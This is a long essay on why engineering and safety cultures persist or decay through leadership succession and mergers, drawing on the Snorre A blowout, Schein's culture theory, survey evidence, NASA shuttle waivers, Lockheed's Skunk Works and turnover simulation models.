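# How engineering cultures survive or decay across leadership succession and mergers

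## What an engineering culture is and how to tell whether it has survived

An engineering culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation makes technical decisions, especially when schedule or cost pressures favour a different choice. Founders usually start it. It comes under strain during a succession, when someone replaces the founder or top leader, and after a merger, when managers begin integration (combining the two organisations' leaders, staff, rules and systems). Lockheed's aircraft-design shop Skunk Works, the US nuclear navy, Boeing and NASA have each been through at least one of these events, with very different results. So have several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

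The differences show up in fairly small decisions. In November 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil was preparing to rework an old well under its Snorre A platform in the North Sea. The well's steel casing had had holes since 1995. An inner sleeve covered them, and a plug farther down held back the reservoir pressure. The first plan was to pull out the sleeve with the plug intact. On 2 November the planners agreed to punch through the plug first, partly because the sleeve would help guide the tool, but nobody worked out how this would affect pulling the sleeve afterwards. Employees questioned the control of the well, but their objections had no effect. A meeting to review the risks was postponed to 19 November, and then the drilling rig finished its previous job two days early.

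Statoil's unit moved the rig over, began work on the 19th and cancelled the meeting. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) describes how gas then came up through the old holes, dug craters in the seabed close to the platform's anchors and surrounded the platform with a cloud that happened not to ignite. Another kind of organisation would have let the rig stand idle until the meeting had taken place, and its managers would have told the crew why.

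### Assumptions, values and practices

Most writers on the subject start from the work of the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) defined culture as "the pattern of basic assumptions which a given group has invented, discovered, or developed" while learning to cope with its problems. These include external problems, such as finding customers and surviving, and internal ones, such as who holds power and who belongs. The assumptions must have worked well enough for members to think them valid and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

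On this definition, a founder's convictions become a culture only after the group has tried them and seen them work. By then people have largely stopped noticing them, which makes the culture durable but also hard to ask about.

Schein's later work divides culture into three layers, summarised in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). The surface layer is visible practices and objects, such as meetings, dress, office layout and who gets ahead. The middle layer is the values stated in policies and mission statements, and the deepest is unstated assumptions. On Snorre A, the risk meeting in the calendar was a visible practice, but the assumption that an idle rig is money lost overrode it. New management can change the surface layer in a week, but assumptions change last.

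Schein listed ten ways a founder passes assumptions on to other people, ranging from the explicit (charters, creeds, the design of buildings) to the implicit (the criteria for hiring, promoting and expelling people). He observed that the three most important were the leader's own example, what the leader attends to and measures, and how the leader reacts in a crisis. *Embedding Mechanisms*, a short summary of the 2010 edition of his book, gives a later list of six primary mechanisms, which omits charters and includes how leaders allocate resources.

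One of Schein's anonymous cases, "Founder C", ran a manufacturing company. He would forgive a bad result, but he raged in public at any manager who failed to report a budget overrun. He also tolerated disobedience when it led to a better outcome, so his subordinates learned that disobeying was less risky than doing something they knew to be wrong. An engineer who wants to call a stop needs superiors who hold roughly that assumption. Founders don't automatically create such a culture. "Founder B" set up financial firms, handed them to managers and stayed away, and the firms' cultures varied with the managers. "Founder A", a retailer obsessed with quality, had trouble seeing how his own demands on managers undermined it.

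Schein drew all this from watching a dozen or more entrepreneurs over several decades, without measurements or a comparison group. The list is an experienced observer's judgement about what matters and is best treated as a set of hypotheses.

Safety culture is the part of an engineering culture that determines how much weight a hazard gets and what happens to the person who reports it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident, according to the group's later report, *Safety Culture* (1991). People quickly adopted the term but used it loosely, so the 1991 report defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get the attention their significance warrants. Meeting this definition requires attention in proportion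 to the hazard, which is more demanding than general caution.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It means that people gradually accept departures from a technical standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a passage in which Vaughan says that insiders grow so used to the behaviour that they no longer see it as deviant, although outsiders still do.

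### Good results, written rules and survey scores

A run of good results is weak evidence of a sound culture, because serious accidents are rare even where the culture has decayed. Success can also make the decay worse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second shuttle disaster, found that managers had judged the vehicle robust because it had come back before, when they should have relied on engineering data and tests. On Snorre A, the crew killed the well and the platform survived, thanks to people who had spent years keeping the installation running and who trusted one another's skill. The cancelled meeting would look harmless if judged only by deaths and lost platforms.

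Written rules are also a poor guide to whether a culture has survived. On Snorre A, the planners included the step that opened the reservoir to satisfy an industry standard. They wanted to pump concrete below the plug so that gas and oil could not flow between layers of rock. The platform manager saved the installation by breaking company rules that called for full evacuation. Schein (2014), in a paper for the IAEA, describes a hospital where doctors did not wash their hands often enough despite rules and persuasion campaigns. When someone sincerely asked them why, they talked about inconvenience and lost time, and their answer led to the easy-to-reach dispensers now on hospital walls. The IAEA's group had made the general point in 1991 that good practices are not sufficient if people apply them mechanically.

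Survey scores have a poor record as a measure of culture, even though they are based on what people say they think. Researchers ran a safety culture survey on the Snorre A platform in 2003, the year before its blowout. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the results with two later investigations and found that the investigators had described the platform in nearly the opposite way.

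*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares how a Royal Netherlands Air Force helicopter squadron rated its own safety culture with the findings of an accident investigation. For each of the questionnaire's 28 items, respondents chose among five descriptions of working life, which ranged from an immature safety culture to a mature one and appeared in scrambled order. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied, and on the whole they described a mature culture. A few weeks later, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. Both pilot and copilot had seen the post, but the copilot decided not to mention it and the pilot chose a path without consulting the crew. The investigators' findings on openness, learning from earlier accidents and the balance between mission and safety fitted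 a less mature culture than the squadron had described. The investigators also traced the accident partly to the crew's freedom to use its own judgement, which the questionnaire counted as a strength.

The word "inversely" in that title is too strong. Both studies were done because an accident followed a survey, so they leave out squadrons and platforms that scored well and then had no accident. Investigators who start from an accident will also tend to find fault. The two cases do support the weaker claim that a good score gives little reassurance.

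Low response rates can also make survey results misleading. When the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own safety office in 2023, 37 per cent of staff answered, and officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up. Those who did not feel free may well have been among the 63 per cent who did not answer. The National Academies' committee, which reviewed that survey, considers survey numbers the least important part of assessing a culture and values the conversations that surveys start. Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, had already conceded that scholars had not agreed on what the concept meant or how to measure it.

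### Tests of survival

Better evidence comes from decisions in which somebody had to give something up. The IAEA group expected every organisation that read its report to respond "But this is what we do already", so it added several pages of questions. The most useful are about cases rather than attitudes. The tests below draw on those questions and on accident investigations, and someone with access to the records could apply each one before and after a change of leadership.

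- Who can halt work, and who pays when they do? The drilling contractor's staff on Snorre A had two reasons to keep quiet. Statoil's office ashore wanted to keep to its timetable, and their own employer had a contract that rewarded uptime, with renewals still to negotiate. A right to stop work is worth little if using it hurts the person's own company.
- How often do they halt it? Zero stops in a busy year can mean sound equipment or frightened staff, so the level matters less than the change. A sharp drop just after a new owner arrives, with the same equipment and a fuller schedule, is a bad sign. A few stops that turn out to have been unnecessary are a good one, because they show people acting on doubt.
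- What happens to their careers? The IAEA's questions include whether anyone can point to a promotion that went ahead or fell through because of the candidate's attitude to safety, and whether people who pass on concerns get rewards and public recognition. The surest check is to take the names of those who stopped work or reported a hazard and see where they are three years later.
- Do people report errors that did no harm? These are the departures that staff soonest cease to notice, so a reporting system that receives only injuries and breakages will miss normalization of deviance until late.
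- Do exceptions to standards expire, and who grants them?

Space shuttle "waivers" are an unusually well-documented example of the last of these. A waiver was a written decision to fly although some part or procedure did not meet its requirement. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reports that NASA had nearly 6,000 on record when Columbia launched for the last time. Of these, 1,672 concerned systems whose failure could destroy the vehicle, twice as many as at the time of Challenger. Most had stood since a purge after the Challenger accident. A two-year review cut the total to about 500. Thousands of the cancelled waivers covered parts that no longer flew or systems that engineers had since redesigned, so the raw count had overstated the danger. The volume of paperwork had also made the waivers that mattered harder to find. An expiry date on each waiver would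 have forced someone to review it again.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, on who can approve changes to requirements. A SUBSAFE programme manager may not adjust a requirement without approval from both the organisation that owns it and the one that verifies compliance.

Managers can game any of these measures once they know it is being tracked. Careers are probably the hardest to fake, because promotions are expensive and everyone at the company draws conclusions from them.

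### Why a succession and a merger are different shocks

A succession changes a company's leadership but at first leaves most of its staff, owners and procedures in place. Schein thought a founding culture could probably evolve only through "hybrids", managers who grew up inside the company and hold its core assumptions but have added some of their own. Outsiders tend to give up or be forced out.

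Even a hybrid has less power than a founder who owns the company to insist on a practice that is unprofitable in the short run. A hired manager has a less secure position and must justify the practice to a stronger board.

A merger changes the leadership, staff and owners' goals at once, and often the rules and filing system too. Saga Petroleum, which had built Snorre A, got into financial trouble, and Norsk Hydro and Statoil bought it in 1999. Hydro ran the platform until 2003, then handed it to Statoil. Most of the crew stayed with the platform, so they changed employer twice in four years and had to learn new routines and find new contacts each time. Wackers and Coeckelbergh report that the crew came to want to "be left alone". Hydro cut running costs before the handover, under an agreement that made Statoil responsible for any later increase. The well's records moved offices twice, and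 the planners could no longer easily retrieve them. Some people on the platform had worked on the well in 1995 and knew about the hole, but the planners ashore hardly involved them.

Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame the business thinking that ran through all of this, and they may be right. But well before any takeover, Saga had left the damaged casing in place and covered it. Wackers and Coeckelbergh also doubt that the crew's knowledge would have made much difference, because under the original plan the damaged section would never have been exposed to the reservoir's full pressure. They do not compare Snorre A with a platform that kept its owner. A merger changes so many things at once that it is seldom clear which of them caused a bad outcome afterwards. A succession under unchanged owners comes closer to isolating the leader's effect.

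### Six explanations

Six accounts compete to explain why some engineering cultures come through these shocks and others do not.

- Leaders preserve the culture, and it lasts for as long as successors attend to, reward and fund what the founder did.
- Experienced staff preserve it through socialisation, the process by which newcomers learn an organisation's habits from leaders and colleagues, and it fades when too many of them leave too fast.
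- Formal authority preserves it: engineers with their own funding, outside a programme's chain of command, must approve every exception to a standard, whoever happens to be in charge.
- Owners' goals decide, because engineers keep the last word only while the owners are willing to pay for it.
- The customer decides, since a contractor stays rigorous when the buyer has enough engineers of its own to judge what the contractor tells it.
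- Culture explains little, and observers who already know how things turned out credit it with the effects of technology, markets and luck.

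## The view that leaders preserve the culture: Skunk Works after Kelly Johnson

If leaders preserve an engineering culture, it should survive best when the founder works beside a possible successor for years, picks that person and then lets go, and when the parent company keeps its own procedures out of the unit. Lockheed's Skunk Works came close to meeting these conditions in 1975, when Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who had founded it in 1943, handed it to Ben Rich. Rich's team went on to build the first stealth aircraft, a design Johnson had scoffed at.

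Most of what outsiders know about how Skunk Works operated day to day comes from Lockheed and from the memoirs of Kelly Johnson and his successor, Ben Rich. All three had reason to admire the unit.

### One manager and a small shop

In June 1943 the US Army wanted a jet fighter within 180 days. Lockheed's factories were already building about 28 aircraft a day, and its chairman, Robert Gross, expected nothing to come of the project. Gross told Johnson to go ahead but to find his own engineers, workers and floor space. According to Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024), a history that quotes both memoirs at length, Johnson bought out a small machine shop, gathered 22 engineers he already trusted, set up his own purchasing department and stretched a circus tent over some crates beside the wind tunnel. The Army assigned six people. Johnson's team delivered the XP-80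 on day 143, and it flew in January 1944.

Johnson kept the method for larger projects. For the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that the CIA paid for, he picked 24 engineers, and the whole project staff peaked at 81 people. The team returned $2 million of a $22 million budget and built six extra aircraft from leftover spares. The SR-71 Blackbird cruised at about 2,000 miles an hour and needed new materials and parts almost throughout, yet its design group had 75 people.

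Designers spent at least a third of the day on the shop floor, and two or three shop workers were usually upstairs in the design room. Mechanics who thought a drawing couldn't be built told the designer directly. Johnson gave yes-or-no answers on the spot, which worked because he understood the whole aircraft. Rich remembered Johnson estimating a temperature at 600 degrees; Rich's own calculation took two hours and gave 614. Johnson also kept quarters to give to anyone who proved him wrong, and he gave away few of them in several decades.

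### What the rules were for

Johnson wrote his practices down as 14 rules. Nicolai (1997), in *Skunk Works Lessons Learned*, printed them with the reasoning behind each, as an engineer at the unit saw it. These are the ones that matter most for technical decisions:

- **Authority.** Rule 1 gives the manager nearly complete control of the programme and has him report to a division president or higher, so that he can settle technical, financial and schedule questions quickly. Rule 2 requires a small, strong project office on the customer's side too, with similar authority. Rule 3 restricts the number of people connected with the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 per cent of the usual figure.
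- **Inspection.** Rule 8 hands basic inspection back to suppliers and forbids repeating it. Nicolai's reason is that quality comes from design and responsible work, and that inspectors can't add it later.
- **Testing.** Rule 9 insists that the contractor fly its own aircraft in the early tests. Johnson thought a company that stopped doing so would soon lose the ability to design.
- **Reporting.** Rule 5 asks for few reports but thorough records of important work. Rule 6 requires a monthly cost review that includes a forecast to the end of the programme, so that an overrun never takes the customer by surprise.
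- **Exceptions.** Rule 10 has both sides agree the specification before the contract, including a section on which important military standards the aircraft will knowingly not meet, and why.

The last of these compares well with NASA's shuttle waivers, which accumulated by the thousand, because Johnson's customers saw the exceptions and the reasons for them before they signed. But none of the 14 rules lets anyone except the programme manager and the customer refuse a technical decision, and rules 1 and 3 together remove most of the people who might have tried.

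Rule 14 protects the other rules by barring pay based on how many people a manager supervises. Johnson claimed to give raises to whoever supervised the fewest people, which removed the usual motive for enlarging a department.

### The handover to Rich

Rich came to the unit from Lockheed's main plant, where he had been frustrated enough to consider running his father-in-law's bakery-delicatessen. He worked on engine air intakes for the U-2 and the Blackbird, and Johnson took him to meetings with military officials. In the summer of 1972 a rival, Northrop, offered him a job setting up its own version of Skunk Works. According to Lockheed Martin's *Ben Rich* (2020), Johnson responded by telling Rich that he would retire in three years and recommend him for his post. By then they had worked together for 18 years.

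Rich took over at a bad time. The unit had finished building Blackbirds several years earlier, military spending was falling as the Vietnam War ended, and Lockheed had needed federal loan guarantees in 1971 to avoid bankruptcy. A new leader in that position could easily have avoided risk.

Within months of Ben Rich succeeding Johnson, Denys Overholser, a 36-year-old mathematician and radar specialist, brought him an idea from a paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which showed how to calculate the radar energy reflected by a flat surface and its edges. Overholser explained that if designers built an aircraft out of flat triangles, a computer could add up the reflections and search for a shape that returned almost none. The resulting shape was faceted and ugly, especially to engineers who knew aerodynamics, and sceptics called it the "Hopeless Diamond".

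Johnson, who had retired and was now a consultant to the unit, dismissed the calculations as "theoretical claptrap". A wooden model then reflected almost no radar, and Johnson lost a quarter to Rich in a bet. He paid but told Rich not to spend it until the aircraft flew.

The stealth design did fly, with a computer making constant corrections to keep it stable. The Air Force asked for two prototypes in 14 months under the name Have Blue, and Rich saved time and money by taking hardware from other programmes. He also put doubting engineers through classes in stealth. The operational version, the F-117, first flew in June 1981 and entered service in 1983. Nicolai reports that the unit's management team for the F-117 never exceeded about 30 people and that the Air Force's office was of similar size. The workforce was much larger, reaching 4,000 during production.

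In Schein's terms, Rich was a hybrid. He gave up the belief that the unit existed to build aircraft that flew superbly, but kept the habits of backing one engineer's idea and settling the argument with a test. If Skunk Works had relied on Johnson's judgement alone, its stealth work would have ended in 1975. This case is the best evidence for the leadership view, because the culture outlived Johnson's authority and produced a good decision that he opposed.

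Skunk Works changed heads in 1975, but most of the designers, mechanics and shop-floor workers stayed, and Overholser was already on the staff. We therefore cannot tell from this one handover what Rich contributed and what the people around him would have done under another competent insider.

Lockheed was also protecting the Skunk Works less. The Gross family no longer ran the company, and executives approved the F-117 production contract reluctantly, on condition that a monitoring system warn them of any slip. The Air Force sent a team of civil servants to examine the whole programme. Rich took this as an insult, although the team had only praise for the work. He and Johnson both believed that outside review would ruin the unit, but they probably overstated the danger, because the F-117 succeeded under more review than Johnson had ever accepted.

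### After Rich

Rich's retirement banquet took place in January 1991, on the day F-117s went into action over Iraq. His successor, Sherman Mullin, had managed the F-117 programme, so Johnson's second successor had also learned the work inside Skunk Works. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, during a wave of consolidation in the defence industry. In 2000 the merged company put Skunk Works and its other aircraft businesses into a single division run from Fort Worth, Texas.

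Nicolai wrote his paper two years after the merger and still urged readers to use the 14 rules, warning that they fail unless the customer agrees to them. He also wanted every programme to rank cost first and to give up performance or stealth before letting cost change at all. He expected resistance, since companies often put performance or stealth first, and thought some people would never change. The merger need not explain this emphasis on cost, because Johnson had watched costs closely too and customers had begun to set hard price limits by the time Nicolai was writing. Even so, Nicolai's priorities are quite different from those of an engineering culture in which technical soundness comes before cost.

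One of his two examples was DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone with a one-page specification and a price of $10 million each. A DarkStar crashed on its second flight in April 1996, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1999. The unit had more success with the X-35, the prototype that won the contest to become the F-35 fighter.

Later heads came by a different route from Rich's. Jeff Babione, who took over in 2018, had been running the F-35 programme. In January 2025 Lockheed Martin (2025) named OJ Sanchez to replace John Clark, who moved to a corporate technology post. Sanchez, a former Air Force F-22 pilot, had joined the company in 2014 and was leading its F-16 and F-22 business. Babione's and Sanchez's appointments may have been good, but they look like rotations among a large company's senior managers, and neither man was chosen by someone who had worked for Johnson for two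 decades.

Sanchez arrived during a series of losses on secret work. Stone (2021) reported a $225 million loss on a classified development programme in Lockheed's aeronautics business. Aviation Week's *The Debrief*, on what it called the unit's biggest secret, later put total losses on one such contract at $335 million. Trimble's *Risks ‘Contained’ On Future Losses By Secret Lockheed Program* reported a further charge of $410 million for the last quarter of 2024. Lockheed's finance chief told investors the following February that the risk was "pretty well contained".

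In July 2025 Lockheed booked another $950 million in charges on the programme. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses, mostly linked to continued strife on classified* (2025) reports that a new finance chief had re-examined the programme's assumptions after problems reappeared early in the year. It puts the late-2024 charge at $555 million. The total was about $1.8 billion in June 2026, according to Lockheed Martin's quarterly filing (2026). The filing identifies the programme only as part of the aeronautics business. Press reports, including Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Flags $1.6 Billion in Charges as New CFO Digs Deep* (2025), and an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense link it to Skunk Works.

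These losses don't prove that the culture decayed, because part of the damage came from the contract. Nicolai had advised in 1997 that a development contract should never be fixed-price, because every American one from the early 1980s had ended in cancellation or a loss for the contractor. Lockheed signed one anyway. Under the cost-type contracts he recommended, the government would have paid for most of the same overrun, and investors might never have heard of it.

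The causes given in the filing include worsening software performance, a revised test plan and safety-critical design changes after an unspecified "discrete event". A sound engineering culture should stop to make such changes at the company's own expense. The forecasts are harder to excuse, because a programme described as "contained" in February was $950 million worse by July, which defeats the purpose of rule 6.

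The public record beyond that programme is mixed. Lockheed lost the contest for the Air Force's next fighter to Boeing in March 2025. The X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft that Skunk Works built for NASA under a 2018 contract, first flew in October 2025, about four years later than planned.

### Speed, skill and crashes

Johnson's rules are about building quickly and well with few people. To judge whether the result was also a safety culture, we need to know what happened when a hazard and a deadline conflicted. The crash record is partial evidence of this.

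The unit lost aircraft from the start. Milo Burcham, Lockheed's chief test pilot, died in an early P-80 in October 1944 after a fuel pump failed. Accidents destroyed 12 of the 32 SR-71s. Both Have Blue prototypes crashed, in 1978 and 1979, and the first crash ended pilot Bill Park's flying career. Someone had cross-connected the flight-control wiring of the first production F-117, so it went out of control on take-off in April 1982 and badly injured its pilot, Bob Riedenauer. Independent checks before flight are meant to catch faults like this, and Johnson's unit prided itself on having few of them.

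These losses are hard to judge without the records of other companies' experimental aircraft from the same years, many of which also crashed. The SR-71's losses reflect operations as well as design, because the US Air Force flew it for decades in conditions no other aircraft faced. Nicolai lists a willingness to accept risk, by both contractor and customer, among the usual features of the unit's projects. The customers had reason to accept it, since Rich noted that perhaps 100 servicemen had died on reconnaissance missions before the U-2.

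Johnson was also willing to abandon a method that proved dangerous. In July 1966 a D-21 drone struck the Blackbird variant that had just launched it, and a crew member, Ray Torick, drowned. Johnson ended launches from that variant, and B-52 bombers later launched the drone at a much lower speed.

The unit considered hazards, but it relied on the man in charge to judge them. Nobody had the standing that Admiral Hyman Rickover gave his reactor engineers in the US nuclear navy. Johnson said his theory was to tailor the systems to the degree of risk, which is defensible for a prototype that a test pilot flies over a desert but a poor model for airliners, whose passengers have not agreed to the risk. Skunk Works seems more fairly described as a culture of speed and technical skill, in which safety depended heavily on the skill.

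### Copies, customers and secrecy

If a good leader with the right rules were enough, more companies should have copied Skunk Works. Johnson thought they didn't because executives don't want a unit they cannot control and managers want large staffs. For those reasons, he told Rich in 1972 that he would bet his ranch against Northrop's plan. Good Science Project holds that events at Northrop proved him right. Yet in 1981 Northrop beat a Lockheed team to the contract for the B-2 stealth bomber, so its engineers had evidently found another way to do original work.

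Two attempts inside Lockheed are more informative, because Johnson was involved in both. One involved Agena, a rocket stage for launching spy satellites. Its first twelve test firings had failed, even though Lockheed's missile division had 1,206 people in quality control. Johnson set up a small Skunk Works there, cut quality control to 69 people and returned responsibility to the suppliers. The thirteenth firing succeeded. One success after twelve failures could be luck, as Rich half admitted, but Johnson also reported that the team finished in nine months the work it had scheduled for 18.

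Johnson had Jack Real, who managed the Army's Cheyenne attack helicopter program, and six supervisors follow his own operation for six months, but their program still grew large. Within another six months, their purchasing department was larger than Johnson's entire engineering department, which was handling seven projects. Ten Army test centres and bases had a say in the program, and 145 Army staff were working on the helicopter when the contract ended. The CIA and Air Force together never had more than six people working on the U-2 and SR-71.

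Johnson's training was therefore not enough for the Cheyenne team. On Agena, a single CIA official, Richard Bissell, was in charge on the customer's side. Johnson reorganised Agena himself and only advised on Cheyenne, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that his method needed a customer organised to suit it.

Secrecy helped keep that customer small. Rule 13 restricts outsiders' access, and Nicolai recommends restricting it even where security does not require it, because visitors cost money. But secrecy alone could not keep reviewers out. When Rich's people worked on Sea Shadow, a top-secret stealth ship, Lockheed's ocean division put 85 administrators over their six-man team, and the Navy added 50 overseers.

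Nicolai's figures for the length of specifications also show that customers changed their habits while the unit's rules stayed the same. The U-2's specification was 35 pages long in 1954, and the 1979 specification for the TR-1, a later version of the same aircraft, was 91. He blamed the growth on bureaucracy, particularly once a programme passed to conventional management. The trend reversed in the 1990s, when buyers chose to write shorter specifications.

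### What the name proves

Lockheed has registered "Skunk Works" as a trademark, and Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* says the 14 rules are still in use. Jacob Johnson, a director with 19 years at the unit, calls them "absolutely integral" in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside Skunk Works® with Lockheed Martin*. He also describes small hand-picked teams and a deliberate effort to teach new engineers the lessons of past failures. His account carries some weight because he works there, but a name and a list of rules belong to the surface layer of a culture, and a company can keep both for as long as it likes.

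The founding story has already changed a little in the retelling. The director recalls that the XP-80 first flew 143 days after the contract was signed, but the formal contract arrived in October 1943, about four months after work began, and the aircraft flew the following January. Lockheed's own pages differ on whether the team finished seven or 37 days early.

Better evidence would be the number of approvals a programme manager needs today, and what happens to a junior engineer whose odd proposal annoys the veterans. Nearly all of that is secret. More is public about Vectis, a combat drone that Skunk Works is developing. D'Urso (2026), in *Lockheed Martin Expands Vectis Production With Four Additional Aircraft*, reports that the unit plans to build four more and to make the first flight in 2027. If Vectis flies on time, that will be some evidence that the unit can still build a prototype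 quickly, but it won't show whether engineers there can challenge the boss on a technical question and win.

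## The view that experienced staff preserve the culture: hiring, turnover and forgetting

When Ben Rich took over Skunk Works, most of its designers and mechanics stayed. People who think staff preserve a culture would say that their staying mattered more than Rich's leadership. A leader can attend to only a small share of an organisation's technical decisions. The staff decide whether to rerun a test that only just passed or mention a hairline crack, and they mostly follow habits they learned from whoever trained them.

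A company acquires such people by hiring recruits who are already inclined to work the way it does, then putting them beside experienced colleagues long enough to see what those colleagues do when the schedule slips. If a culture survives this way, a founder can leave without much harm as long as newcomers still have enough veterans to copy. The culture is at risk when too many people leave or arrive at once.

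*Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) compared the language that employees of a technology company used in internal emails with the language of the colleagues they wrote to. Newcomers who adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs. Employees who had once fitted in but later resigned tended to write less like their colleagues before they left. Writing like one's colleagues is very different from sharing their judgment about a cracked bracket, but the study does show newcomers adapting and poor fits leaving, and the argument that experienced staff preserve the culture depends on both.

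### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published the best-known formal version of the argument, *Keeping the Faith*, in 1991. They wanted to work from facts that anyone can count, such as how many people join and how long they stay. Carroll distrusted the alternative because, as he later told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006), when companies merge, people "can make up any number of stories" about why their cultures will suit each other.

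Their simulation runs in repeated rounds:

1. Every employee has a score between 0 and 1 for "enculturation", meaning how fully that person accepts the culture management wants. The culture itself could be about safety, sales or anything else.
2. The firm hires people to fill vacancies and to grow. Recruits' scores vary around an average, which is higher if the firm selects carefully.
3. Socialisation then moves everyone's score. Management pulls it towards the ideal and colleagues pull it towards their own level. Newcomers move a lot and long-serving staff move little.
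4. Some people leave. Anyone may go, but those who fit badly are more likely to.
5. The computer records the average score and the spread, and the next round begins.

Harrison and Carroll chose settings to resemble familiar kinds of organisation. Their Japanese-style firm selected recruits carefully, socialised them intensively and kept its people. Other settings resembled an American manufacturer, a government bureaucracy, a professional organisation and a fast-growing start-up.

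The simulated cultures generally settled at a steady level, even with considerable turnover, because socialisation offset the diluting effect of newcomers. Turnover could even strengthen a culture when most of the people who left had fitted badly and the firm replaced them with recruits who were better matched or easier to influence.

Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, reached the same result with a version of the model in which everyone influences everyone else and the tie between two people changes with how alike they are. When influence depended on the cohort in which people joined, higher turnover strengthened the network and made the culture more stable. Harrison and Carroll (2021), in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, extended the original model to growth, decline, top management teams and mergers. They concluded that hiring and exits are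 central, and that anyone who studies socialisation alone will miss some surprising effects.

The simulation's results follow from its assumptions, which may be wrong, so it is better evidence that the staff explanation is coherent than that it is true. Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Agent-based models and hypothesis testing*, complained that models of this type have so many adjustable parts that a modeller can fit them to almost any data. They added that Harrison and Carroll had not checked whether the effects appear in real firms.

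### A simpler model

A much smaller model with invented numbers, simple enough to work by hand, illustrates why growth matters so much.

Suppose a company grows at a steady rate g and its people leave at random at a rate q, both per year. It must hire at the rate g + q, to replace leavers and to grow. People hired some years ago are a small part of today's staff for two reasons: the company was smaller then, and some of them have since left. Adding up everyone hired in the last T years gives the share of staff with less than T years' service:

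share = 1 − exp(−(g + q)T)

A company of constant size that replaces a tenth of its people each year has g + q = 0.1, and 26 per cent of its staff have been there for less than three years. If a company loses people at that rate but doubles in size every year, g + q is about 0.8 and 91 per cent of its staff have been there for less than three years. Half arrived in the past ten or eleven months. Some AI companies have grown about this fast.

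Now let c be the staff's average adherence to a technical standard, from 0 to 1. Leaders enforce a level m, newcomers arrive with a level h, and s is the speed of socialisation. Then

dc/dt = s(m − c) + (g + q)(h − c)

The first term pulls the average towards what leaders enforce, and the second pulls it towards what newcomers bring. Random exits have no effect of their own, because the people who leave are on average like those who stay. The average stops moving when the two pulls balance:

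c = (sm + (g + q)h) / (s + g + q)

With s = 0.5, m = 0.9 and h = 0.4, the slow-growing company settles at 0.82 and the fast-growing one at 0.59, even though their leaders are equally strict and their recruits equally good.

| Company | g + q | Staff with under three years' service | c settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady size | 0.1 | 26% | 0.82 |
| Doubling every year | 0.8 | 91% | 0.59 |
| Doubling, but recruits arrive at 0.77 | 0.8 | 91% | 0.82 |
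| Doubling, but socialisation is eight times faster | 0.8 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Steady size, but leaders enforce only 0.5 | 0.1 | 26% | 0.48 |

The third and fourth rows show what the fast-growing company would have to do to match the steady one. Socialising people eight times faster seems unachievable when nine colleagues in ten are fairly new. Selecting engineers who already hold the standard looks more practical, but it gets harder as the company grows because the supply of such engineers is limited.

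Training also costs money, and another firm may hire the person afterwards. Glance, Hogg and Huberman, in *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, modelled an industry in which managers decide whether to train partly by watching whether other firms do. In the model, high productivity went with low turnover, and a small rise in training could set off very rapid growth in productivity. Chance also affected how the industry developed. This is another simulation, but it suggests why managers might neglect apprenticeship even when they know its worth.

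A merger is easy to add. Suppose the steady company, at 0.82, combines with another of equal size whose people average 0.4. The average drops overnight to 0.61. If the merged company's leaders still enforce 0.9, it climbs back to about 0.75 after two years and 0.80 after four. If they enforce only 0.5, it keeps falling and settles at 0.48. Six months after the merger the two cases stand at 0.66 and 0.58, which no survey of culture could reliably tell apart. (Simulations and experiments on mergers, some of them by Carroll and Harrison, come later.)

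In the equation, the damage from mixing the two workforces is temporary, but the damage from a change in what leaders enforce is permanent. This counts against the view that experienced staff preserve the culture, but it follows from the equation's assumption that only leaders teach the culture.

### What the small model leaves out

People also copy one another. If half of what employees absorb comes from colleagues chosen at random, the leaders' pull is half as strong. Colleagues pull some people up and others down, so their influence doesn't change the average. In the steady company, the average then takes about two years to move halfway to a new level, instead of 14 months. Colleagues' influence therefore slows the decline after a bad succession but does not prevent it. The decline would be slower still if, as Harrison and Carroll assumed, long-serving people hardly change and newcomers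 learn mainly from them.

Who talks to whom also matters. Wilhite and Fong simulated firms with no managers, where people learn only through contests with their neighbours. Some people in the model respond to circumstances and others always make the same choice. The loser of each contest copies the winner, and if both choose correctly, the one with more practice at that choice wins. In a 100-person firm where anyone could meet anyone, the flexible approach took over in 44 per cent of runs. In a hierarchy of the same size it took over in 2 per cent, and in firms of 900 it never did. With nine people, the flexible approach won about three-quarters of the time under most arrangements. These are toy organisations too, but they suggest that growth can change a culture even if the company hires the same sort of person as before.

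Exits are also selective. Harrison and Carroll assumed that the people who fit worst leave first, which helps the culture. But after a takeover or a change of direction, the people most attached to the old standard may be the ones who resign. Offers of paid departure, like those that reduced NASA's staff in 2025, may appeal most to people close to retirement. If a fifth of the steady company's staff leave and all of them score a perfect 1, the average falls from 0.82 to 0.77. The average counts everyone equally, so it falls only slightly even if those leaving include the only two people who know why a test exists.

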